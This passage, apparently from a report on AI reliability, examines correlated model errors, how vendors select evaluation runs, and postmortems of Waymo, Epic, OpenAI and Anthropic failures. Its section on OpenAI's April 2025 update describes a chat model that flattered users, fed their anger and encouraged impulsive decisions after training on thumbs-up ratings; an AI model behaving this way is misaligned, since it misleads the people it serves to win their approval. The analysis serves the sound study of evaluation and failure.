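Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may help less than it would if the versions failed independently, not that it is useless. Their result also came from a single small application. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written after supporters of the method objected, they describe the study as a test of one hypothesis, that the versions' failures are statistically independent.

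Language models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. In one dataset, every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than the 12.7% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, so voting may become less useful as systems approach 100% accuracy.

In some cases a vote is less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often produced a different one, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

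In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) points out that no method of choosing among models' answers can score above 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. This limit applies to voting and to routing, which sends each question to the model that seems best suited to it. Chen tested 67 models on 330 problems from the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark. All of them failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%.

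Developers usually measure the correlation between pairs of models, but on this test those correlations implied that all 67 models would fail together on only 2.3% of problems. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for β is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of the 17 problems may also have faulty answer keys, in which case the true accuracy of voting could be higher than the scoring can show.

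Developers may not be able to close a wide gap between the best model and this ceiling. On a mixture of easier benchmarks, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and choosing the right model for every question would have scored 96.7%. Chen tried four automatic routers, and the most successful gained only about half a point over the best single model. When the leading models disagreed, the wording of the question gave little indication of which one would be right.

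The same problem affects panels of models that check other models' work. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on the same set of items and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. A standard formula converts k judges with average correlation φ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole set would have been less than one.

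### Narrowing the task and handing over doubtful cases

A company can also reduce failures by giving the system fewer kinds of work. The support agent in the earlier example succeeded on 99.9% of routine requests and 60% of unusual ones, and 5% of real requests were unusual. If the company passes every unusual request to a person, the agent's success rate rises from 97.9% on all requests to 99.9% on those it still handles. If the company's software recognises only half of the unusual requests, the rate rises to 98.9%, because the ones it misses still cause most of the failures.

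When a task is narrow enough, a program can sometimes prove that its answer is correct. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 Go problems that programs solved by searching for a proof. Each proof establishes whether a particular group of stones can survive whatever the opponent plays. KataGo's ordinary evaluation of a position can't guarantee that answer, but KataGo has to play whole games, while each proof covers only one problem.

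When nobody can list the difficult cases in advance, the system may be able to flag them. In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and hands over the rest. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, which is the share of cases the system answers. It also lowers the error rate among those answers if the confidence estimates are informative.

Suppose an agent with 95% reliability receives 1,000 requests and hands over the 100 it is least confident about. If those include 45 of the 50 requests it would have failed, it makes 5 errors in the 900 it answers, and its reliability on those is 99.4%. If its confidence is no better than a guess, the 100 requests will include about 5 it would have failed, and its reliability will stay at about 95%. The most accurate agent in the Princeton study was close to the second case, because its confidence barely distinguished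 its successes from its failures.

Disagreement between two systems can also show that one of them may be wrong. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 control system that disconnected if its two programs differed by more than a set amount, leaving the crew to use backup procedures. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when two programs disagreed. Stopping on disagreement is easier than voting because it doesn't require determining which program is right, but it does require a safe way to stop.

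The arithmetic again depends on whether the systems fail on the same cases. Two independent systems that are each 95% reliable agree on about 90.5% of cases, even if they always make the same mistake when both are wrong. When they agree, they are right 99.7% of the time. If 3% of requests are misleading, as in the voting example, they agree on 96% of cases but are right only 96.8% of the time when they do.

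Agreement between repeated answers from one model has the same weakness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined questions on which GPT-4.1 and Claude models chose the same wrong option. In one comparison, agreement scores across repeated runs on those questions averaged about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. The study had only 46 shared questions, so the figures are rough, but all four of its models were wrong on six of them. Accepting answers with high agreement would have let many of these shared errors through.

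The ring attack on KataGo shows the same limitation on inputs its developers had not foreseen. In games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture. A system that called for human help whenever this estimate became uncertain would usually have done so too late.

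## What do outside tests find when a vendor chose the original evaluation?

Buyers see a system's score but rarely see how the vendor removed its last failures. The vendor has often decided what the score measures, and can choose the tasks, the metric, the cases to leave out, the setup and the run to publish. Each choice can raise the score without the vendor saying anything false.

Suppose a support agent completes 98% of returns, 92% of address changes and 80% of disputed payments, and that these make up 70%, 20% and 10% of its requests. Its maker could truthfully publish any of these figures:

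| What the maker reports | Score |
|---|---|
| All requests, one attempt each | 95.0% |
| The same, without disputed payments, because their correct outcome is arguable | 96.7% |
| Returns only | 98.0% |
| The best of ten runs on 500 returns | about 98.9% |
| Returns, counting a success if either of two attempts works | 99.96% |

The last two figures assume that failures occur at random. The maker could also change the set-up, for example by giving the agent the order number at the start of every conversation, although real customers often can't find theirs.

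OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how much the choice of run can affect reported scores. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. Astra's reported hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the score OpenAI listed for a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Some changes favoured competitors, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a healthcare test.

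OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. If so, the choice of run could explain the whole difference between published scores of 98% and 99.5%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI's technical document did not give the number of items in the hallucination test, which a reader would need to work out the margin of error. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI was not surprised by late changes, but wants companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a score.

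A vendor can also pay for the test. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the FrontierMath benchmark and that this became public only when the company announced a score of just over 25% for its o3 model. When Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different subset of the problems, so the lower score did not show that OpenAI's was false.

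### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, sells a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported an AUC, or area under the curve, of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

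*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital on 38,455 stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases and raised an alert on 6,971 stays. Out of every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis. The model caught 22 of these, missed 44, and raised about 159 false alarms. A later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, cites the same results as a sensitivity (the share of cases caught) of 33% and a positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are right) of 12%.

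One proposed cause is that Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, while the Michigan team applied clinical criteria. Another proposed cause is that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well partly by detecting that suspicion, which is of little use to a doctor who does not yet suspect an infection. The skin cancer system described earlier relied on doctors' ink marks in a similar way.

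The result also depends on the unit of scoring. Wong and colleagues got 0.63 by counting each hospital stay as one case. When they scored each prediction by whether sepsis followed within a set number of hours, the AUC was 0.72 to 0.76, which just reaches the bottom of Epic's range. Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning that hospitals are supposed to do before using the model.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside studies of the first version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which equals Epic's best. The company's range was therefore attainable in some places and under some definitions, but it poorly predicted how the model would perform at any particular hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* covers five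 of the company's models, including ones that predict readmissions and missed appointments, and concludes that they performed worse and less consistently in outside studies than in Epic's own.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. The first version used the same fixed weights everywhere. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the second is a collection of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own records, and that it uses an international consensus definition of sepsis. In an outside test on 227,091 hospital stays at four health systems, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92.

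Epic's claim that it improved the model therefore appears to have held up, although tests of the two versions did not all use the same patients and scoring rules. Part of the gain may come from fitting the model to each hospital. Such tuning is narrow but useful as long as the hospital uses the model on patients like those it was fitted to. It also makes a good result at one hospital weak evidence of how the model will perform at another, and the study recommends that each hospital run its own test.

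The new version still raised many false alarms, which can happen even with a high AUC when a condition is rare. If 5% of patients have sepsis, and a model flags 80% of them along with 15% of everyone else, fewer than one in four alerts are correct.

### Legal research tools

Courts have fined lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT made up. Legal publishers responded with tools that search a database of real documents and then have a language model write an answer from the results. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

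Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these tools in *Hallucination-Free?*. They registered their 202 questions and scoring plan in advance so that they could not drop awkward cases. The questions covered general research, the law of a particular court or period, and simple facts, and some contained a false premise. For example, they asked why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case, when she had joined the majority. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

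Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and gave fully correct, supported answers to 65%. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, made by Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on 33% and gave fully correct, supported answers to 42%. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on 17% but gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. GPT-4, a general model without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%, which supports the vendors' more modest claim that searching a database reduces hallucination.

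The advertised 100% and the measured 17% are compatible because the first covers only whether linked citations are real, while the second covers whole answers. A link can lead to a real case that does not support the sentence citing it. LexisNexis said that it had promised only that the linked citations were real, and that its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination than the study found. A buyer who took the slogan to cover whole answers would have been badly misled, but LexisNexis's engineering did eliminate links to cases that do not exist.

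Thomson Reuters first objected to the study's choice of product. The initial version covered only its Practical Law tool, because the company had not given the researchers access to its Westlaw tool. After objecting, the company granted access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated more often. The company also said that its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy on questions like those its customers ask. This could be true, since the researchers deliberately included hard questions, and their results don't show how often the tools fail in ordinary work. But Thomson Reuters did not publish its tests, so nobody outside the company could check the questions or what it counted as accurate.

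Later independent tests of other products were more favourable. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI put 200 research questions to three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT and to a group of lawyers. The AI systems scored 74% to 78% overall and the lawyers 69%. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw were not tested, so the results don't show whether those two products had improved.

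*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which law students did realistic legal tasks with Vincent AI (a tool that searches a legal database), with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while work done with o1-preview contained more. The students could correct the tool's mistakes before handing in their work, as a lawyer would, so the trial measured the tool and its user together.

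### Private tests on a public leaderboard

A vendor can choose which of its results to publish even when someone else runs the test. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers to their own question and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that a few large companies could test many unreleased versions of their models privately and make only the best one public. The paper identified 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4.

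When a vendor tests many versions and picks the top scorer, luck helps decide which one wins, as with the 200 versions of the support agent. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model and got ratings 17 points apart, with four other models ranked between them. If ratings vary by luck with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top-rated of 27 equally good versions will score about 20 points too high on average. In a direct contest, 20 points means winning about 53% of votes instead of 50%, a small advantage but enough to change the order of closely ranked models.

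LMArena replied that any developer may submit several versions, and that testing them helps developers find the one people prefer. It also said that it publishes a rating only for the model a company releases, and that new votes after release remove the effect of luck on an early score. This answers much of the objection about luck, provided that enough new votes arrive and the company releases the version it tested.

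The version of Llama 4 that Meta promoted in April 2025 was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and it ranked second on LMArena. The publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd. LMArena said that Meta had not followed its policy as intended, and tightened the rules. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said that the company had "fudged" them, according to Forlini. More votes would not have corrected this gap, because voters preferred the experimental version's style.

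Singh and colleagues also tested whether data from the leaderboard helps a developer fit a model to it. They trained copies of one model on data with different shares of Arena conversations. The win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 questions taken from the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% with no Arena conversations to 49.9% with a 70% share. The score on the knowledge test MMLU did not improve. These results are consistent with a narrow gain, although learning to answer the questions people ask is also useful. LMArena objected that a language model grades Arena-Hard, so the experiment did not show the same gain in human votes.

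### The two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports. These percentages are not shares of games solved. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation that runs the benchmark defines the score for a completed level as

min(1.15, h/a)²

where h is the number of actions in a human baseline and a is the number that the AI took. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and no game can score above 100%. A model that finished every level with 19% more actions than the baseline would score about 70%. So would one that played most levels efficiently and left some unfinished.

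In ARC Prize's own account, an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories raised the score of the September model, GPT-6 Astra, from 62.7% to 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard software of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and short notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the oldest part disappeared too.

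These scores come from 55 hidden, "semi-private" games out of the benchmark's 135. Another 25 are public, and the remaining 55 are reserved for a competition. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send the semi-private games to the company's servers. In its testing policy, ARC Prize requires companies to agree to keep none of the data but acknowledges that some could leak over time.

Much of the evidence suggests that the adapter is a fair way to use the model. It contains no advice about the games. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the adapter relies on documented features available to any developer, and OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products. Faisal also reports a gap for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 97.5% versus 49.8%.

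Software fitted to particular games can fail to help on others. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build supporting software around three public games, then tried it on the other public games. With one package, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The adapter, by contrast, brought GPT-6 Astra's score close to 100% across the whole set of unpublished games.

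A detail in ARC Prize's results also fits the explanation that memory causes the gap. With the standard software, GPT-6 Astra did better with private reasoning turned off (35.2%) than with a low amount of it (17.5%). A model without private reasoning may do more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the standard software carries forward to the next turn. With the adapter, turning reasoning off lowered the score only slightly, to 96.7%.

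In July, OpenAI argued that the standard set-up was holding its models back, based on results from the public games, the only ones it could run itself. Its two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on those games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the model's output to about a sixth. At the time, according to The Decoder, ARC Prize defended a single standard set-up without provider-specific settings as the fair way to compare models. ARC Prize's own tests in September supported OpenAI's claim, finding that the settings had a large effect on hidden games with a newer model. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

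The adapted score is still easy to misuse. The Next Web points out that many reports, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's adapted score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard set-up. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up. A buyer whose software discards the model's reasoning between steps should expect a result closer to 62.7% than to 99.9%.

So the 30-point difference is probably not a sign of fitting to the test. But the model could still be fitted to this kind of test, which would make both of its scores too high. *ARC-AGI-3* warns of "domain-specific overfitting", in which developers train a model on large numbers of artificial games that resemble the benchmark. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier puzzle sets. While solving one of those puzzles, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to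 a colour by its code number, although the prompt had not named the benchmark or explained the code.

ARC Prize gave the hidden games rules that overlap little with those of the public games, to make such training less useful. It also watches the gap between public and hidden scores for signs of leakage. The gap is hard to interpret at present because the April paper describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, while the current ARC Prize policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set.

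GPT-6 Astra's results on tests of other skills are mixed. It scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, the same as the model it replaced, according to The Next Web. It hallucinated much less on a knowledge test but did worse on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. That it did not improve as much on these tests as on ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence of a narrow gain, but a real ability to learn unfamiliar games might do little for a banking test. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and said the key unknown was how robust the ability is.

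The last point or two of the adapted score is weaker evidence than the rest. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with the adapter at six levels of reasoning effort and got scores from 96.7% to 99.9%, with an average of 98.3%. The highest score came from the third-highest effort level, while maximum effort gave 98.6%. ARC Prize's policy is to use single runs rather than averages, so luck may explain much of the difference between levels. OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6%, and the version that Forlini saw online gave 99.99%, under a note that its scores were "the maximum at any effort". The same model's distance from a perfect score was therefore 140 times smaller in the online version than in the draft.

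## What have failures of deployed systems shown about the tests they had passed?

Once a system is in use, its vendor no longer chooses the inputs. When the system fails, the vendor or a regulator sometimes publishes a postmortem explaining how it failed and why earlier checks missed the problem. Waymo's driverless cars are a useful case because they have a strong safety record but also well-documented failures.

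### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a regularly updated comparison between its cars and human drivers. Through June 2026, the cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. That is about 183 crashes, compared with about 1,024 expected at the benchmark rate. They had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 expected.

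Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the areas where Waymo operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. They give more weight to the places where Waymo's cars drive most, because some districts are more dangerous than others. They also raise the human injury rate, since an estimated 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. This correction is uncertain, but without it Waymo's cars would still have about three-quarters fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. The analysis makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag went off, and Waymo's cars have 82% fewer of those.

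The benchmark counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, the human record has two crashed vehicles in 200 miles. If a Waymo drives 100 miles and then hits a human driver's car, Waymo's record has one crashed vehicle in 100 miles. Both rates are one per 100 miles, as they should be. Counting the first case as a single crash would make the human drivers look twice as safe as Waymo.

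The percentage reduction also depends on the human drivers in each city. Waymo's injury-crash rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco but 71% in Phoenix, although Waymo's rates in the two cities are similar. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would be a stricter benchmark, but nobody has good figures for how many miles they drive.

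These results are evidence that the cars' skill extends to new places. Austin and Atlanta joined the service later than the other cities, and their rates of 0.52 and 0.81 are within or close to the range elsewhere. That supports Patel's suggestion to Karpathy that a finished car should work in a new city. However, the two rates are based on only about 18 crashes, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

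Outside researchers have also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, but a higher rate in Austin. Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two results cover different periods and kinds of crash. The institute's data also end before Waymo opened its Austin service to the public in 2025, so they probably include few miles there.

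The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Newer cars have better safety equipment, which could explain part of Waymo's advantage over drivers overall, so the second comparison is the fairer one.

The crash record is still too small to compare death rates, which would require many more miles of driving. It also includes only events in which something touches the Waymo vehicle, so a Waymo that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not affect the 82% figure.

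### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October after learning from a media report that a Waymo car had come out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus.

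According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault came from a conflict between two features. Engineers had designed the cars to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", including school buses. This did not cause the fault until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the update, the software could wrongly judge that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car would then move off.

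Stopped school buses are a routine hazard that Waymo had planned for, but its release checks missed how a general improvement in prediction would interact with an older rule. This illustrates Littlewood and Strigini's point that changing a program can introduce a new fault.

Waymo identified the problem in October, tested a correction and installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. But the Austin school district, which had reported 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, said they continued after software updates. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* lists five in November and one on 1 December. Some of the November cases may have happened before the car involved was corrected, but the December case happened after every car had the correction.

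The next documented case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up children. According to a preliminary account from federal accident investigators, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved.

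In this case, the car stopped correctly, but referring its doubt to a human assistant led to a violation. A company measuring only the car's software might count the case as a success up to the assistant's reply, while a parent at the bus stop would count it as another failure of the same service.

In November 2026 NHTSA began a formal review of whether the correction had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The correction therefore did not end the violations, but it may have made the cars much less likely to pass any given bus. Most incidents could still have come later because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while the investigation stayed open for almost a year after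 the correction and Waymo's fleet grew in the meantime.

To tell whether that happened, we would need the numbers of incidents and of encounters with stopped school buses, before and after the change. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny, notes that the total number of incidents is hidden. It also reports Waymo's statement that the company has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a violation can lead to a citation only if somebody records it.

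### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 homes and businesses at its height. Many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo's engineers had foreseen dark traffic lights. A few days after the outage, the company explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but they sent so many requests for confirmation at once that the assistants fell behind, and some cars waited too long in the road.

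Suppose that 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and an assistant needs one minute to answer. About 17 assistants, working nonstop, can handle the load. If a blackout makes each car ask every five minutes, the company needs 200. With only 17, the service would fail even if every car could handle every junction correctly. A test that sends one car at a time to a traffic light that has lost power would not reveal this problem.

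Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was smaller. Its remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with fewer requests, and to improve its emergency plans. Waymo can check its staffing calculations by simulating outages, but the traffic of a citywide blackout is harder to reproduce. Fewer requests also mean fewer human checks, so the company has to show that the cars are reliable enough without them.

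### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a freeway construction zone. Five more Waymo cars did the same on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had taken operational measures to improve how the cars recognise and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered an active work area.

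NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes. The software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Roadworks and cones are common, and the Phoenix closures had been planned. The difficult part was recognising a particular arrangement of signs and cones at speed, or choosing between two hazards.

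Waymo's correction was broader than a rule for one arrangement of cones. It improved recognition of construction zones, raised their priority over other hazards and slowed cars whenever the software detected that they might be in one. Waymo also tried to keep cars away from planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help. It began installing the software on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

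The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Three more followed on 9 November, when three cars all entered one closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

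California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones and noted that they had continued after the corrective measures that followed the May incidents. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country. It said there had been no injuries or collisions. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November the company was still working on a permanent remedy.

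This sequence resembles the experiments on Go, where retraining stopped known attacks but left the program open to new variants. The resemblance is imperfect because nobody was searching for ways to trick the cars, and the public accounts don't describe the autumn closures in enough detail to show how they differed from those in May. The June correction's effect on the failure rate also can't be calculated without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly. The correction may have prevented most incursions and still have been inadequate for a fleet that drives past roadworks every day.

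Waymo's published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so its 82% figure does not apply to the roads where these failures happened. Even if freeways had been included, incursions without a collision would not have changed the result. The low injury rate can be accurate and the state's ban on freeway driving still justified, because a regulator also has to consider what might happen the next time a car enters a lane where people are working.

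A second recall in November arose from an officer directing traffic by hand. A car obeyed the officer's signals, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had finished updating its cars for this problem on 6 November. The car had interpreted an unusual instruction correctly but lost track of it when the officer was hidden, so a test with only clearly visible hand signals could have missed the weakness.

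The quickest remedy for some hazards is to keep the cars away from them. In April 2026 an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove into it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo avoided faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding as an interim measure. Like the freeway suspension, such a restriction can reduce failures immediately without making the car any better at handling the hazard.

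### When a whole fleet shares a fault

Waymo's cars run closely related software, so many of them can make the same mistake on the same day. If each of 4,000 cars has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stalling in traffic on a given day, an average of four will stall each day, whether or not the failures are related. If the cars fail independently, more than a dozen will stall on the same day about once in ten years. If every failure has a shared cause, all 4,000 will stall on one day in a thousand and none will stall on the other days. A city can cope with the first pattern far more easily.

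Correlation also changes how much evidence the successes provide. The 7,000 dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed in December were a large sample for estimating how well a car handles a dark junction, but a sample of one for estimating how well the fleet handles a citywide blackout. Similarly, a thousand cars passing the same well-marked lane closure provide little evidence about how cars handle a closure with different signs.

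The average is more informative about ordinary injury crashes, because most of these involve separate encounters with other road users, and one crash usually does not make another more likely. Shared faults therefore do little to weaken Waymo's 82% as a description of past driving, but they make it less certain as a forecast, because one software release could change how every car behaves within weeks.

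Shared software also speeds up repairs. Waymo installed its first school-bus correction on more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, far faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 human drivers. However, any new fault introduced by an update spreads just as quickly.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

Language-model services can change even faster, since a company can replace the model behind millions of conversations in a day. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

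OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes to training, including a new reward based on whether users gave a reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so their ratings could reinforce sycophancy.

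Before its release, the update did well on offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared prompts, and in A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their responses with those of other users. OpenAI's release process included no evaluation specifically for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

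The A/B test could not have independently checked for this fault, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked and then tested whether users liked it. A model that learned to please people in the short term could do better in both training and the test while giving worse advice. Testing with more users would have measured their approval more precisely without revealing the harm.

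This is a form of overfitting, though no test answers had leaked. The model may have pleased new users just as reliably as those in the trial. If so, fresh test cases scored in the same way would have confirmed the gain, even though it was in the wrong quality.

The testers' unease is harder to interpret than it appears with hindsight, because OpenAI has not published how often testers feel that a model is slightly off before a release that turns out well. Their warning should have counted for much more if they rarely feel this way than if they do before every release. OpenAI responded by promising to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics are good, and to add sycophancy evaluations.

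### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs

In August and early September 2025, users of Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models, none of which came from training.

The first bug sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for very long texts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change in how the company distributed work raised that to 16% in the worst hour. The second was a configuration error that occasionally made models produce Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious mistakes in code. The third was a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. When some servers chose the next token, this fault could exclude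 the most likely one.

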